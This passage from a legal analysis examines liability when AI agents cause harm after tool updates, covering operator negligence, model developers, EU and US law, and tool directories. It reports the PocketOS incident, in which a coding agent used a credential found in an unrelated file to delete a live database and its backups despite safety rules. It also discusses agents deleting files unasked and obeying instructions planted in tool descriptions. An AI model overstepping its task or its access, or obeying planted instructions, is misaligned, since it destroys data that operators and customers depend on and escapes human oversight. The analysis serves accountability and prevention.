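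European tenants have a further claim over their files under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which requires the agency to protect personal data against accidental loss. A tenant who suffers damage from a breach of the law can claim compensation unless the agency proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. The agency would also have to prove that its security measures were appropriate, which would be hard if its document-reading tool had permission to delete documents.

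An operator that rewrites a tool takes on more liability. Under the EU's product liability rules, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. The letting agency used the tool as the provider delivered it, so this rule does not apply to it.

### What a careful operator would have done

Negligence law asks whether the operator took the care that a reasonable business in its position would have taken, and whether that care would have prevented the harm. Judge Learned Hand expressed the standard of care as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), an American case about a barge that broke loose. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

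*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the loss it would prevent and *L* is the size of that loss. European courts weigh similar factors without using the formula.

Suppose an employee of the letting agency could have replaced the broad credential with a read-only one in an hour, at a cost of 50 euros. The loss was 360,000 euros, so skipping this work was careless if the probability of such a loss was above about 1 in 7,200. Now suppose a specialist would charge 50,000 euros a year to inspect the code of every update. The agency would have to pay for this only if the yearly probability of the loss exceeded about 14 per cent. A court will rarely have reliable figures for *P*, but the comparison shows why it would expect some precautions and not others.

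| Precaution | Effect at the letting agency | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the credential to reading | blocks the refunds and the deletions | some clients can obtain a wider credential without asking a person |
| Refuse automatic updates | keeps an installed package as it was | cannot keep the old version of a hosted tool running |
| Save the approved tool definitions | prevents nothing alone, but allows a comparison | shows nothing if the provider changes only the code behind them |
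| Check regularly for changes | reveals the new actions | misses any harm done before the next check |
| Require confirmation of payments and deletions | holds each one until an employee approves it | the employee may approve without reading |

The agency's most serious failing is that its credential was too broad, because a narrower one would probably have prevented the whole loss. The agency has a partial defense if the provider's list of scopes led the agency's software to request too much access. That defense is weaker if a consent screen listed payments and an employee clicked through it.

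The missing confirmation step is almost as damaging, because it would have been so little trouble. The tool could only read before the update, so a rule requiring approval of payments and deletions would have produced no prompts until the agent first tried one of the new actions. The agency would probably have had to enable the step itself.

A court is less likely to criticise the agency for accepting updates automatically, since updates also repair security flaws. As a compromise, the agency could sensibly accept updates that leave the list of actions and inputs unchanged and hold the rest for review. It can do this with a hosted tool too, by having its software block new actions until an employee approves them.

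Failing to save the old definitions did not cause the loss, so it cannot make the agency liable by itself. But it makes the agency's defence harder, because the agency needs those definitions to prove that it approved a read-only tool. Backups affect the size of the claim. If the agency had kept a separate copy of the tenants' files, it could have restored them for much less than 60,000 euros.

### PocketOS: a broad credential without an update

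An agent with a broad credential can cause serious harm even if no tool changes. On 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes how Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credential problem while working in a test environment. The agent found a different credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion took nine seconds and removed both the live database and the backups that PocketOS relied on.

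Crane had created that credential to add and remove web domains, and he writes that Railway gave no warning that it could also delete data. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, acknowledges that the credential had the widest access available, which was more than the work required. Narrower ones existed, but the setup process did not make clear which one to choose. Each company had an interest in blaming the other, so their agreement on the main point is good evidence.

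Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have chosen a more limited credential. Crane claims that Railway's credentials were all-powerful, while Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a single workspace or project, and in some cases to one environment within a project. These limits restrict where a token works, but not what it can do there. Railway also had finer permissions, but it designed them for outside apps, so it is unclear whether Crane could easily have obtained a credential that could only change domains. A court should not blame an operator for failing to choose an option that the provider did not offer.

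PocketOS had also given the agent written safety rules, and the agent broke them. As Brinsa observes, the agent never exceeded the access it had. Writing "do not issue refunds" in its own agent's instructions would not have adequately protected the letting agency if it left the credential unchanged.

PocketOS was a victim of the deletion, but it was also the operator its customers depended on. The following Saturday morning, rental firms had drivers arriving and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild the records from payment histories, calendars and emails. If those firms had sued, PocketOS would have had to explain why the credential was stored where an agent could find it, and why it relied on backups kept in the same volume as the data. Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

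Crane blamed his suppliers, but *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reported that many people online blamed Crane himself. Crane said he had contacted lawyers, although neither his account nor Railway's mentions a lawsuit. Railway later recovered the data and gave deletions requested by software the same 48-hour delay that deletions from its dashboard already had. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware) interpreted Railway's post as a partial admission of fault. American courts generally do not accept a later fix as proof of earlier negligence.

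### The defence that the operator could not have known

The letting agency can argue that the provider changed the tool without telling anyone. How much this helps depends mainly on how long the change had been in place before the harm.

Suppose the provider hosted the tool and added refunds to it at nine in the morning, and the agent issued the first refund at ten. Even a business that checked its tools every day could have missed the change. Software that compares each new tool list with the saved one would have caught it, but none of the products Ameur and colleagues tested asked for new approval when a tool's inputs widened. A court would hesitate to demand more from a letting agency than the usual products provide.

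But following common practice is not a complete excuse. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held tug owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but radios were cheap and available. As software for comparing tool definitions becomes cheaper, operators will find it harder to defend themselves by saying that nobody else uses it.

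The defence is much weaker after nine days, because a weekly check would have revealed the refund action before the agent used it. Tools change often enough that an operator should expect some change during the life of an agent, even if it cannot predict which one. If the provider sent a message and nobody at the agency read it, the defence fails almost entirely.

Even on the day of the update, the defence covers only the agency's failure to notice the change, not the broad credential or the missing confirmation step. The agency can be liable without having foreseen this particular update, because negligence law generally requires a defendant to foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it happens. Anyone who gives a reading tool permission to make payments can foresee a wrong payment.

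The defence works best for an operator that limited its credential properly but whose agent still caused harm. This could happen if the provider put "delete files" under a "manage documents" scope that the agent needed for its ordinary work. It could also happen if an update secretly changed what an existing action did, as in the postmark-mcp case, where an employee asked to confirm each email would have seen nothing unusual.

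### The deployer's duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will give some operators specific duties. It calls the operator the *deployer*. The *provider* develops an AI system and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A letting agency that buys a finished agent is a deployer, but one that assembles its own agent from a model and several tools may also be the provider.

Hennis explains that Article 26 requires the deployer of a *high-risk* system to follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer must also monitor the system, stop using it and report it if it appears dangerous, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. A deployer that did all this would have had a reasonable chance of noticing the letting agency's refunds before they reached 300,000 euros.

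These duties do not apply yet. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, report that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as education and the administration of justice, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Even then, Article 26 won't cover many agents, because an agent is not automatically high-risk. An agent that files documents and reads an account balance probably isn't, but one that assesses whether prospective tenants can afford the rent might be, since the list of high-risk uses includes evaluating people's creditworthiness. Draft guidelines from May 2026, described by Gardhouse and colleagues, would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer alone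 would not be enough if the other materials pointed to a high-risk use.

A deployer takes on the provider's heavier duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a *substantial modification* to one, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the high-risk requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

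A silent expansion could fit this definition. Suppose the provider of a tenant-screening agent assessed it as a system that only reads documents, and designed the human oversight accordingly. If a tool update lets the agent delete those documents, that oversight may no longer be adequate. But Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to whoever makes the modification, and the operator only kept using the system. The operator's position would be different if it had connected the new tool or enabled the new actions itself. The Act does not make clear whether a tool provider that updates its own product also modifies every agent that uses it.

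The AI Act does not itself give the tenants a right to compensation. The duties it imposes may still influence a negligence case, because a court can use them as guidance on what a careful operator does.

### Whether operators should bear final responsibility

Burgess argues that final responsibility belongs to the agent's owner. His "Downstream Principle" is based on a service recipient's freedom to accept or refuse what the supplier offers. By this principle, an operator that accepts a tool under the usual terms uses it at its own risk, and its agent must protect people from harm and fix any problems it causes third parties. Burgess makes exceptions for serious bugs and for tools that do not work as advertised, and accepts that negligence can change how blame is divided.

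The principle gives the tenants a clear person to sue and rewards operators that choose their tools carefully. It is less convincing for silent expansion, because an operator cannot refuse an offer it has not seen. The letting agency accepted a tool that read documents. If the provider advertised it as read-only, Burgess's exception may place some responsibility on the provider.

Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, similarly argues that the law should treat AI agents as legal agents of whoever deploys them. He reasons that if a company has to answer for a human employee's mistakes but can disown an AI's, it has a reason to replace the employee merely to escape liability.

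Small operators object that they cannot inspect what they use. PocketOS had paid for a leading model and written safety rules but still did not understand what its credential could do. Gardhouse and colleagues note that companies earlier in the chain generally have more technical expertise, while the deployer knows more about how it uses the system. They also warn that software providers have sometimes pushed risk management onto their customers, which works badly when customers have no practical control.

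This objection is strong for reading code or detecting hidden behaviour, but weaker for checking a credential with an understandable list of permissions or using a setting that requires approval of payments. The letting agency did not need an engineer to see that a document reader should not be able to issue refunds. A fair standard would expect small operators to use the controls their suppliers explain to them, but not to audit the suppliers.

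Some losses would remain even if every operator met that standard. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care cannot remove the risk. If a hosted tool changes an hour before the harm and the operator took reasonable care, a negligence claim against the operator fails. The tenants must then pursue the provider or bring a claim that does not require fault. If the law treated the agent like an employee, the operator would have to pay the tenants and then try to recover the money from the provider. That is fairer to the tenants, who had no say in choosing the tool, but a small agency might need insurance to survive the cost.

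## Deciding whether the model developer is liable

The update made refunds possible at the letting agency, and the credential permitted them, but a language model generated the refund calls. The company that trained the model did not write the new actions, approve them or grant access to them. A claim against the company must therefore concern how the model behaved once the new actions were available.

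### What the model contributed

Suppose an employee told the agent to return every deposit listed in a spreadsheet, and the spreadsheet contained the wrong account numbers. Before the update, the agent could only have replied that it couldn't pay anyone. After the update, it found the "issue refund" action and used it to send the refunds. The model used the new action sensibly, and the causes of the loss were the spreadsheet, the credential and the unannounced update. If instead the spreadsheet was correct and the model miscopied the numbers, the model contributed to the loss. The investigator should compare the account numbers in the refund calls with those the agent had read.

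Suppose an employee asked only for a list of tenants with incomplete documents, and the agent also deleted the incomplete files. The update made the deletion possible, but a model that kept to its task would have left the files alone. Similarly, in the PocketOS deletion, an agent with a task in a test environment wiped a live database.

A model may also follow instructions planted in a tool's description. If an intruder had added an instruction to the document tool's description to delete each file after reading it, the model might have done so. The intruder would bear most of the blame, but a model that ignored the instruction would have prevented the loss. *MCPTox* (2025), a test of planted instructions in the descriptions of real MCP tools, found that many leading models often followed them and rarely refused. Newer models may resist better, so a claimant would need results for the model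 the agency used.

To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs the model's full input, including the employee's request, the operator's standing instructions, the tool definitions and any text the tools returned. Rerunning the task with that input helps, but a model can respond differently each time. If the deletion does not recur in 100 reruns, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), which is high for an agent that performs many tasks a day. The investigator should also check whether the developer replaced the model during the nine days, because a hosted model can change as easily as a hosted tool.

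### When a model's behaviour is a defect

If the agency built its agent on a model it reaches over the internet, the model is a component of that agent. Section 5 of the American Restatement, which the tool provider could also cite in its own defence, makes the supplier of a component liable in either of these situations:

- The component itself is defective, and the defect causes the harm.
- The supplier substantially participates in integrating the component into the finished product, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

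The rule protects the supplier of a non-defective part. For example, a company that makes non-defective valves does not have to inspect every boiler that contains one.

The unrequested deletion is the best candidate for a defect in the model itself. A claimant would argue that the model tends to take irreversible steps beyond its task, whichever tools the operator connects. To prove a design defect, the claimant would usually also need to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. If several other models available at the time leave the files alone when given the same input, a safer design was probably feasible. But one bad choice is weak evidence of a defect, because every model makes mistakes and the developer could reply that this one makes them rarely. None of the rulings discussed so far sets an acceptable error rate.

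Instructions planted in a tool's description are a harder case, because a model has to act on the description to some extent to use the tool. A developer can still train the model to reject instructions unrelated to the tool's purpose, such as an order to forward emails from another service. The claimant has a fair case if the planted text was crude and comparable models ignored it, but a poor one if all of those models would have followed it too.

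A developer does not substantially participate in an agent's design merely by selling a model that can call tools. Under the Restatement's commentary, technical advice alone is not enough either. But if the developer's engineers designed the agent with the agency, or the developer sold the finished agent, it may be liable because the agent's software accepted a changed tool list without requiring anyone's approval, even if the model behaved well. A developer that also runs a tool directory has separate responsibilities as a reviewer.

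In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), the US Supreme Court considered manufacturers' responsibility for parts that other companies added later. The manufacturers had sold equipment for Navy ships without the asbestos parts it needed to work. The Court held that, under maritime law, a manufacturer must warn users if its product requires the added part, it has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous, and it has no reason to believe users will realise this. A language model does not require a document tool that can delete files, so the letting agency's case would fail the first test. A developer whose agent worked only with one particular tool would be in a weaker position.

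The developer would also argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, observes that AI systems produce outcomes that neither their developers nor their deployers can fully anticipate. But a defendant need only foresee the kind of harm. Although no developer could have predicted this particular update, any developer that sells a model for use with tools can predict that some tools will delete files or move money, and that the actions those tools offer will change.

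The developer has a stronger argument that the harm was unforeseeable when it depends on a peculiarity of one tool. Suppose the update added an action called "archive" that permanently erased files. If a model used it when asked to archive old documents, that use would be reasonable given the misleading name, and the tool provider would be the proper defendant.

The EU's product liability rules lead to similar results. A model developer could use the component maker's defence by arguing that the agency designed an agent with an excessive credential and no confirmation step. That defence would be stronger against a claim about the refunds than against a claim that the model deleted files nobody had asked it to touch.

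### What EU law requires of model developers

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their own systems. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required the developer of such a model to write documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build on the model, so that they can understand what it can and cannot do. An annex to the Act lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses and, where relevant, how it interacts with outside software. Developers of free and open-source models are mostly exempt from this duty.

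Developers of the most capable models must also test them, including with simulated attacks, and reduce any *systemic risks*, meaning dangers large enough to affect the whole EU. Wrong refunds at one letting agency would not normally be a systemic risk.

The agency should have had access to the model's documentation if it assembled its own agent. If it bought a finished agent, the documentation would have gone to the seller. Either way, Article 53 concerns the model and does not require its developer to report changes to someone else's tool, so the developer could comply fully without telling anyone about the refund action.

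*Regulating AI Agents*, by Gardhouse and colleagues, raises the argument that a model provider cannot foresee every tool setup in which customers will use its model. That is a good reason not to expect advice on every setup, but a weaker reason for failing to test how the model behaves with common types of powerful tool. A developer can give its model simulated tools that delete files or make payments, count how often the model uses them without being asked, and publish the result. If the developer of the letting agency's model knew that it tended to use such tools unasked and left this out of the documentation, the tenants could cite the omission as evidence of carelessness.

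The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. In the podcast *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to one AI system.

### The White House preference for lawsuits

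The Trump administration prefers the threat of lawsuits to new safety rules, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate".

Existing law does not reliably make the model developer liable. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), law professor Ryan Calo says courts are unlikely to hold AI makers liable without proof of fault, at least if judges see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove the company was careless in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, while standards for reasonable practice are still emerging. Stanciuc adds that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its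 own.

Members of Congress have responded with proposals that treat model developers quite differently.

### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would create a federal claim against developers and deployers of AI systems. Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee.

Under the bill, a developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, or a product that was defective and unreasonably dangerous when sold or distributed. The last ground would apply even if the developer had taken all possible care. The bill defines design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product", so a developer could hardly avoid liability by arguing that it never intended the model to delete files.

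Under the bill, unlike the EU Directive, financial injury by itself counts as harm. But only individuals and federal and state attorneys general could sue under it, so the tenants could use it, while the agency, as a company, apparently could not.

Developers would have a defence to the no-fault claim if a *substantial modification* was the sole cause of the harm. The bill defines this as a deliberate change by a deployer that alters the system's purpose, function or manner of use, and that the developer did not authorise and could not reasonably anticipate. The update in the letting agency's case does not qualify, because the tool provider made it without any action by the agency. The model developer would instead have to argue that its model was not defective or did not cause the loss.

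The bill might also treat the tool provider as a developer. Its definition of an AI system covers software that facilitates actions using "algorithmic or computational methods", which could describe many ordinary tools. The tenants could then bring the same federal claim against the company that wrote the refund action.

A deployer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Connecting a tool as the developer intended doesn't count as either. If the developer is a party to the case, within the court's jurisdiction and able to pay, the court would have to dismiss such a deployer from the case if it asked. If the developer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, the deployer could be liable in its place and then seek repayment from the developer.

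This would work badly for silent expansion. Suppose the tenants sued the letting agency and a solvent model developer. The agency could leave the federal case even though its broad credential was the most obvious failing. The developer would have to stay and defend a model that may have behaved sensibly. The tenants might still sue the agency for negligence under state law, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict. The agency would probably argue that its right to dismissal creates a conflict.

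### The AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act

Senator Hawley has also introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act with Senator Murphy, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, published on 1 October 2026. Earlier that day, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) had described it as a bill he planned to introduce.

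The bill concerns hacking and would amend the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it failed to adopt reasonable safeguards when it knew or should have known that its agent could hack. Operators would be liable for what Roll Call calls reckless deployment.

The letting agency's agent probably did not commit hacking, because it used a valid credential for actions that the credential permitted. The bill would matter more if a changed tool led an agent to break into a system. The developer's liability would then depend on its own safeguards, regardless of who had changed the tool.

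Representative Lori Trahan's proposal, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, goes furthest. She announced it on 7 October 2026 (Targeted News Service). It is a discussion draft, published for comment before she formally introduces a bill. According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

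Under such a rule, the tenants would not have to show that the developer tested its model badly. The developer would mainly argue that the update and the credential, not the model, caused the loss. The final wording on causation would therefore determine whether a developer pays for an unannounced change to someone else's tool.

| Proposal | Status | When the developer is liable | Effect of a tool provider's update |
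|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | introduced September 2025, referred to committee | fault, a broken promise or a defective product | not a substantial modification, so no special defence |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | introduced by 1 October 2026 | no reasonable safeguards against foreseeable hacking | matters only if the agent hacks |
| CLAIM Act | discussion draft, October 2026 | harm by its agent, even if it took reasonable care | leaves a dispute over causation |

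The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills it has not passed by then will lapse. Their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

### Whether developers should pay for changes they did not make

Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees gaps in the law on harm by AI agents, especially concerning model developers. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, wants the law to change so that AI companies answer for what their systems do. The concern behind this position is that an agent can cause serious harm even when no one can be proven careless, which leaves the victim to bear the loss.

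There is also a good economic argument for making the developer pay for unrequested deletions, whoever added the delete action. According to an article in Lawfare, the developer is generally best placed to reduce an AI agent's risks because it chooses the training data, the design and the safeguards. It can also spread the cost among its customers through its prices. In the letting agency's case, the developer could train the model to ask before deleting anything, which would benefit every customer. The agency could limit the credential, but it could not retrain the model.

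Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, goes further and compares developing the most advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The law makes people pay for harm from such activities even if they were careful, because the activities are uncommon and can create large risks despite precautions. The comparison is somewhat persuasive for catastrophic risks, but it fits the letting agency poorly because office software that files documents is common and a read-only credential would have prevented the loss.

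There is also an economic argument against developer liability when the model behaved sensibly. The tool provider could have put refunds under a new scope, and the agency could have required confirmation of payments, but the model developer could have done neither. If the developer had to pay, it might charge more or restrict payment tools, but tool providers would have no more reason to announce their updates.

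The developer's servers received both tool lists, so a claimant might answer that the developer saw the change. But to spot the new refund action, the developer would have to store and compare every customer's lists, including those of customers whose agreements require it not to keep any data.

Ramakrishnan raises a different objection in the Yale Journal on Regulation, that the prospect of lawsuits may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing their models' risks. A developer that measures how often its model deletes files without being asked is also producing evidence for future claimants. Ramakrishnan still calls for regulation, under which government bodies or neutral experts would check that developers investigate these risks properly.

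Others think it is too early for courts to judge AI developers at all. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier objects that norms for AI are still new and that differing state liability rules would disadvantage smaller developers, as Weil (2025) recounts in *The Case for AI Liability*. This objection is persuasive for unusual failures that nobody knows how to test for, but less so for a model that deletes files while preparing a list, because a developer can test for that with a simulated tool and an ordinary office task.

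### The claim against the letting agency's model developer

The tenants' files and the misdirected refunds need separate treatment, because the model may have behaved well in one case and badly in the other.

| What the agent did | Strength of a claim against the developer |
|---|---|
| Paid the wrong accounts because an employee supplied them | weak, because the model followed a reasonable instruction |
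| Copied correct account numbers wrongly | possible, if the claimant can show a defect or carelessness |
| Deleted files that nobody asked it to delete | strongest, especially if comparable models would have left them alone |
| Deleted files because of a planted instruction | depends on how easily a well-designed model would have ignored it |

Even a strong claim against the developer may recover little, because it is subject to the same limits as a product claim against the tool provider. For the refunds, the agency would depend largely on its contract with the developer. Model developers' standard terms usually limit what business customers can recover, and the developer would point out that the agency let a model make payments without anyone checking them.

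## Deciding whether whoever approved the tool is liable

Before the letting agency connected its document tool, someone had approved it as read-only. The reviewer may have been a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that runs a tool directory, an outside certifier, or one of the agency's own employees. None of them wrote the refund action, so a claim against the reviewer has to concern the reviewer's assurance. That claim depends on what the reviewer had examined, how long the assurance was meant to last and who relied on it.

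### How the directories treat updates

OpenAI and Anthropic each run a directory of tools for their models. Both have changed their published rules on updates, so a claimant needs the rules that applied on the day the tool changed.

OpenAI used to require a new version and a fresh approval for every change to a published tool list, including edits to a tool's name, description or inputs. In the forum thread *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, jbrodriguez asked why an edited description had not appeared in ChatGPT, and a reply explained that the directory served a reviewed snapshot. One developer in *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission* waited about two weeks for approval. With a wait that long, the letting agency's agent could not have issued refunds nine days after the update.

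The process is now faster. Under OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, as they stood on 23 November 2026, OpenAI's software regularly compares the tools on the provider's server with the published definitions. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* describes these scans as daily. The directory removes a deleted tool as soon as a scan detects this. It holds back a new tool until the tool passes automated checks, and keeps the old definition of a changed tool until the new one passes. The review team considers a held update if the provider appeals. An action such as "issue refund" could therefore reach ChatGPT users without anyone at OpenAI having looked at it.

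A company can also connect ChatGPT to a server outside the public directory. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, as of November 2026, ChatGPT keeps a "frozen" snapshot of the tools that the company's administrator approved. New tools become available only after an administrator reviews and publishes an update. On the Enterprise and Education plans, new actions are off by default, and the administrator sees what has changed in existing ones.

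OpenAI does not notify administrators when a change is waiting. A forum reply to Shay-NoodleSeed, in *MCP App updates / notification*, called this "a known limitation". It matters less than it would elsewhere, because an administrator who isn't notified keeps the old tool list. The main drawback is that calls may start to fail.

Some administrators give up this protection in advance. For apps that offer the setting, OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* lists three ways to treat future actions: enable them all, enable only read actions, or disable them all. An operator that chose to enable them all would find it hard to blame OpenAI for allowing one.

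Anthropic gives tool providers more freedom. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* said they could change the tools on a listed server without resubmitting it, with "no scheduled re-review". Claude would pick up the new tools the next time it connected. By 1 December, Anthropic had dropped the phrase about re-review, but providers still did not have to resubmit. A reviewer approves edits to the tool names shown in the directory, but those names are only part of the listing. Anthropic scans each new version of a plugin, which is a package of files rather than a hosted server.

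As of May 2026, Anthropic states in its directory policy that it conducts "both initial and ongoing reviews", so it may look at a hosted tool again. Ongoing reviews need not follow a schedule, so a claimant would have to find out whether and when Anthropic re-examined the particular tool.

| Where the agency found the tool | When new actions reach the agent | Who checks them first |
|---|---|---|
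| OpenAI's public directory | after they pass automated checks | OpenAI's software |
| A custom server in a ChatGPT workspace | after an administrator publishes the update | the agency's own administrator |
| Anthropic's directory | after the provider deploys them and Claude reconnects | possibly nobody |

### What a frozen definition leaves open

None of these arrangements freezes the tool itself. OpenAI keeps "the definition, not a copy of your server implementation", and every call goes to the provider's live server, so the provider can change what an action does without changing its definition. OpenAI acknowledges that server changes take effect before a scan can discover them.

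A new input can also affect a tool whose definition is frozen. OpenAI notes that a custom server may keep working after its developer adds an optional input. The model cannot fill in an input that is missing from the frozen definition, but the server can give that input a default value, which may change what the tool does.

Both directories offer some protection when a tool moves to a different host. OpenAI requires a new plugin and a new review. Anthropic says that when a provider changes the address in its listing, a customer's existing connection keeps the old address. Neither rule helps if somebody else takes control of the old address.

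### The ban on moving money

The letting agency's refund action would probably have broken the rules of both directories. OpenAI's *App Developer Terms*, last updated in December 2025, forbid apps that initiate, execute or facilitate money transfers through OpenAI's services. Anthropic's policy excludes software that transfers money or carries out financial transactions for users, unless Anthropic has agreed otherwise in writing. A tool that only read a deposit account could have qualified for either directory before an update added refunds.

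This lets the tenants and the agency argue that the name "issue refund" was reason enough for OpenAI to hold the new action, which its software had to approve before any customer could use it. To hold Anthropic liable, they would have to argue that it should have looked at the tool again, which is harder because Anthropic had told providers that it did not require resubmission. Either company could reply that the ban binds tool providers and is not a promise to users.

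Awkwardly, the directory that checks updates is easier to sue than the one that does not. A court could avoid rewarding inaction by asking whether a directory's whole approach to updates was reasonable, including a decision not to check them. But that would impose a duty to monitor that neither company has accepted.

### What the directories disclaim

OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, describe third-party apps as "not developed or verified by OpenAI" and leave customers to use them at their own risk. In its terms for developers, OpenAI accepts no duty to monitor apps and makes each developer solely responsible for updates. Developers may not suggest that OpenAI has certified their app. They must also *indemnify* OpenAI, which means covering its losses if a third party sues over the app. OpenAI caps its own liability to developers at 100 dollars.

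Anthropic's directory terms, as of June 2026, are similar. Anthropic may test software at any time but does not have to monitor it, and developers must indemnify the company. Under the *Consumer Terms of Service*, individual customers use third-party integrations at their own risk, but a business such as the letting agency signs different terms.

These clauses could seriously weaken a claim by the agency if it accepted them. They do not bind the tenants, who never accepted them. The indemnity also leaves unchanged what a directory owes an injured person. It only lets the directory recover that money from the tool provider, if the provider can pay.

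A company's other statements to customers can also weaken its disclaimer. OpenAI's help page for workspace customers says that apps in its approved registry "have been reviewed before availability". A customer could reasonably take that as some assurance, even though OpenAI denies in its service terms that it verified the app.

Anthropic has weakened its assurance about verified tools. In late June 2026, Anthropic's *Connector verification* stated that the "Verified" checkmark meant Anthropic had reviewed the tool "for quality and security". By 22 November, Anthropic described a verified tool as one that had met its policy "at the time of review". It added that verification "isn't a security audit" and that the developer can change the tools afterwards.

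Most tools may never reach that level of review. Anthropic automatically scans each submission and by default lists it with a "Community" label. It may then select tools that seem highly useful for Verified review. Anthropic says reviewers run a functional test of each tool during that review.

An agency that chose the document tool in June because of its checkmark therefore has a better argument than one that chose it in December. It should be able to show what the label meant that day and that whoever chose the tool had read it. Even the June wording described a review already completed, so it gave no express assurance about later versions.

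### When a platform is liable like a seller

The EU's Product Liability Directive makes an online platform liable for another company's defective product only if two conditions are met. The platform lets consumers conclude distance contracts with traders, and it presents the product, or otherwise enables the transaction, in a way that would lead an average consumer to believe that the platform itself, or someone under its authority or control, supplies the product.

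Even then, the platform is liable only if the injured person cannot identify a responsible company in the EU, asks the platform to name one, and gets no adequate answer within a month. The platform can also answer by naming the company that supplied it with the product.

A tool directory may not meet the first condition. Customers often use it to connect an account they already have with the tool provider, so whether they conclude a contract there is doubtful. The labels also weaken a claim, since customers can see from "Community" that a third-party developer built the tool.

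The opposing argument relies on how a directory works. Anthropic explains that Claude can suggest tools from the directory when a request calls for one. A consumer who accepts the suggestion without leaving Claude might well think that Anthropic vouches for the tool, and a checkmark makes that belief more reasonable.

If the conditions are met, the platform can most easily avoid liability by naming a responsible company in time. OpenAI should be able to do this because it verifies the identity of each person or business that publishes in its directory. But naming a provider outside the EU may not be enough, because the Directive is meant to give the injured person somebody to sue within the EU.

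The letting agency cannot use this rule because it is a company, but the tenants could, even though they did not choose the tool. They could recover at most the cost of restoring their files, as in a claim against the tool provider.

### Certifiers and the duty to third parties

A certifier examines a product for a fee and lets its maker display a mark or certificate. If the letting agency's provider had obtained a certificate that its tool was safe for tenants' records, the tenants would want to know whether they could sue the certifier without having a contract with it.

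In the United States, the main rule is section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an older volume in the same series as the Restatement on product liability. The Kansas Court of Appeals' *Roe v Kansas Dept Of SRS* quotes it. The rule applies to anyone who undertakes a service for another that they should recognise as necessary to protect a third person or that person's things. They are liable for physical harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care if at least one of these is true:

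- Their carelessness increased the risk of the harm.
- They had taken over a duty that the other party owed to the third person.
- The harm occurred because the other party or the third person relied on the service.

Kansas courts add a threshold requirement that the defendant did more than act and either assumed an obligation or intended to provide a service for someone else's benefit. A firm that certifies a tool specifically for handling tenants' records comes close to meeting it. A directory that scans tools to protect its own users is further from meeting it, because it has never undertaken anything for those users' tenants.

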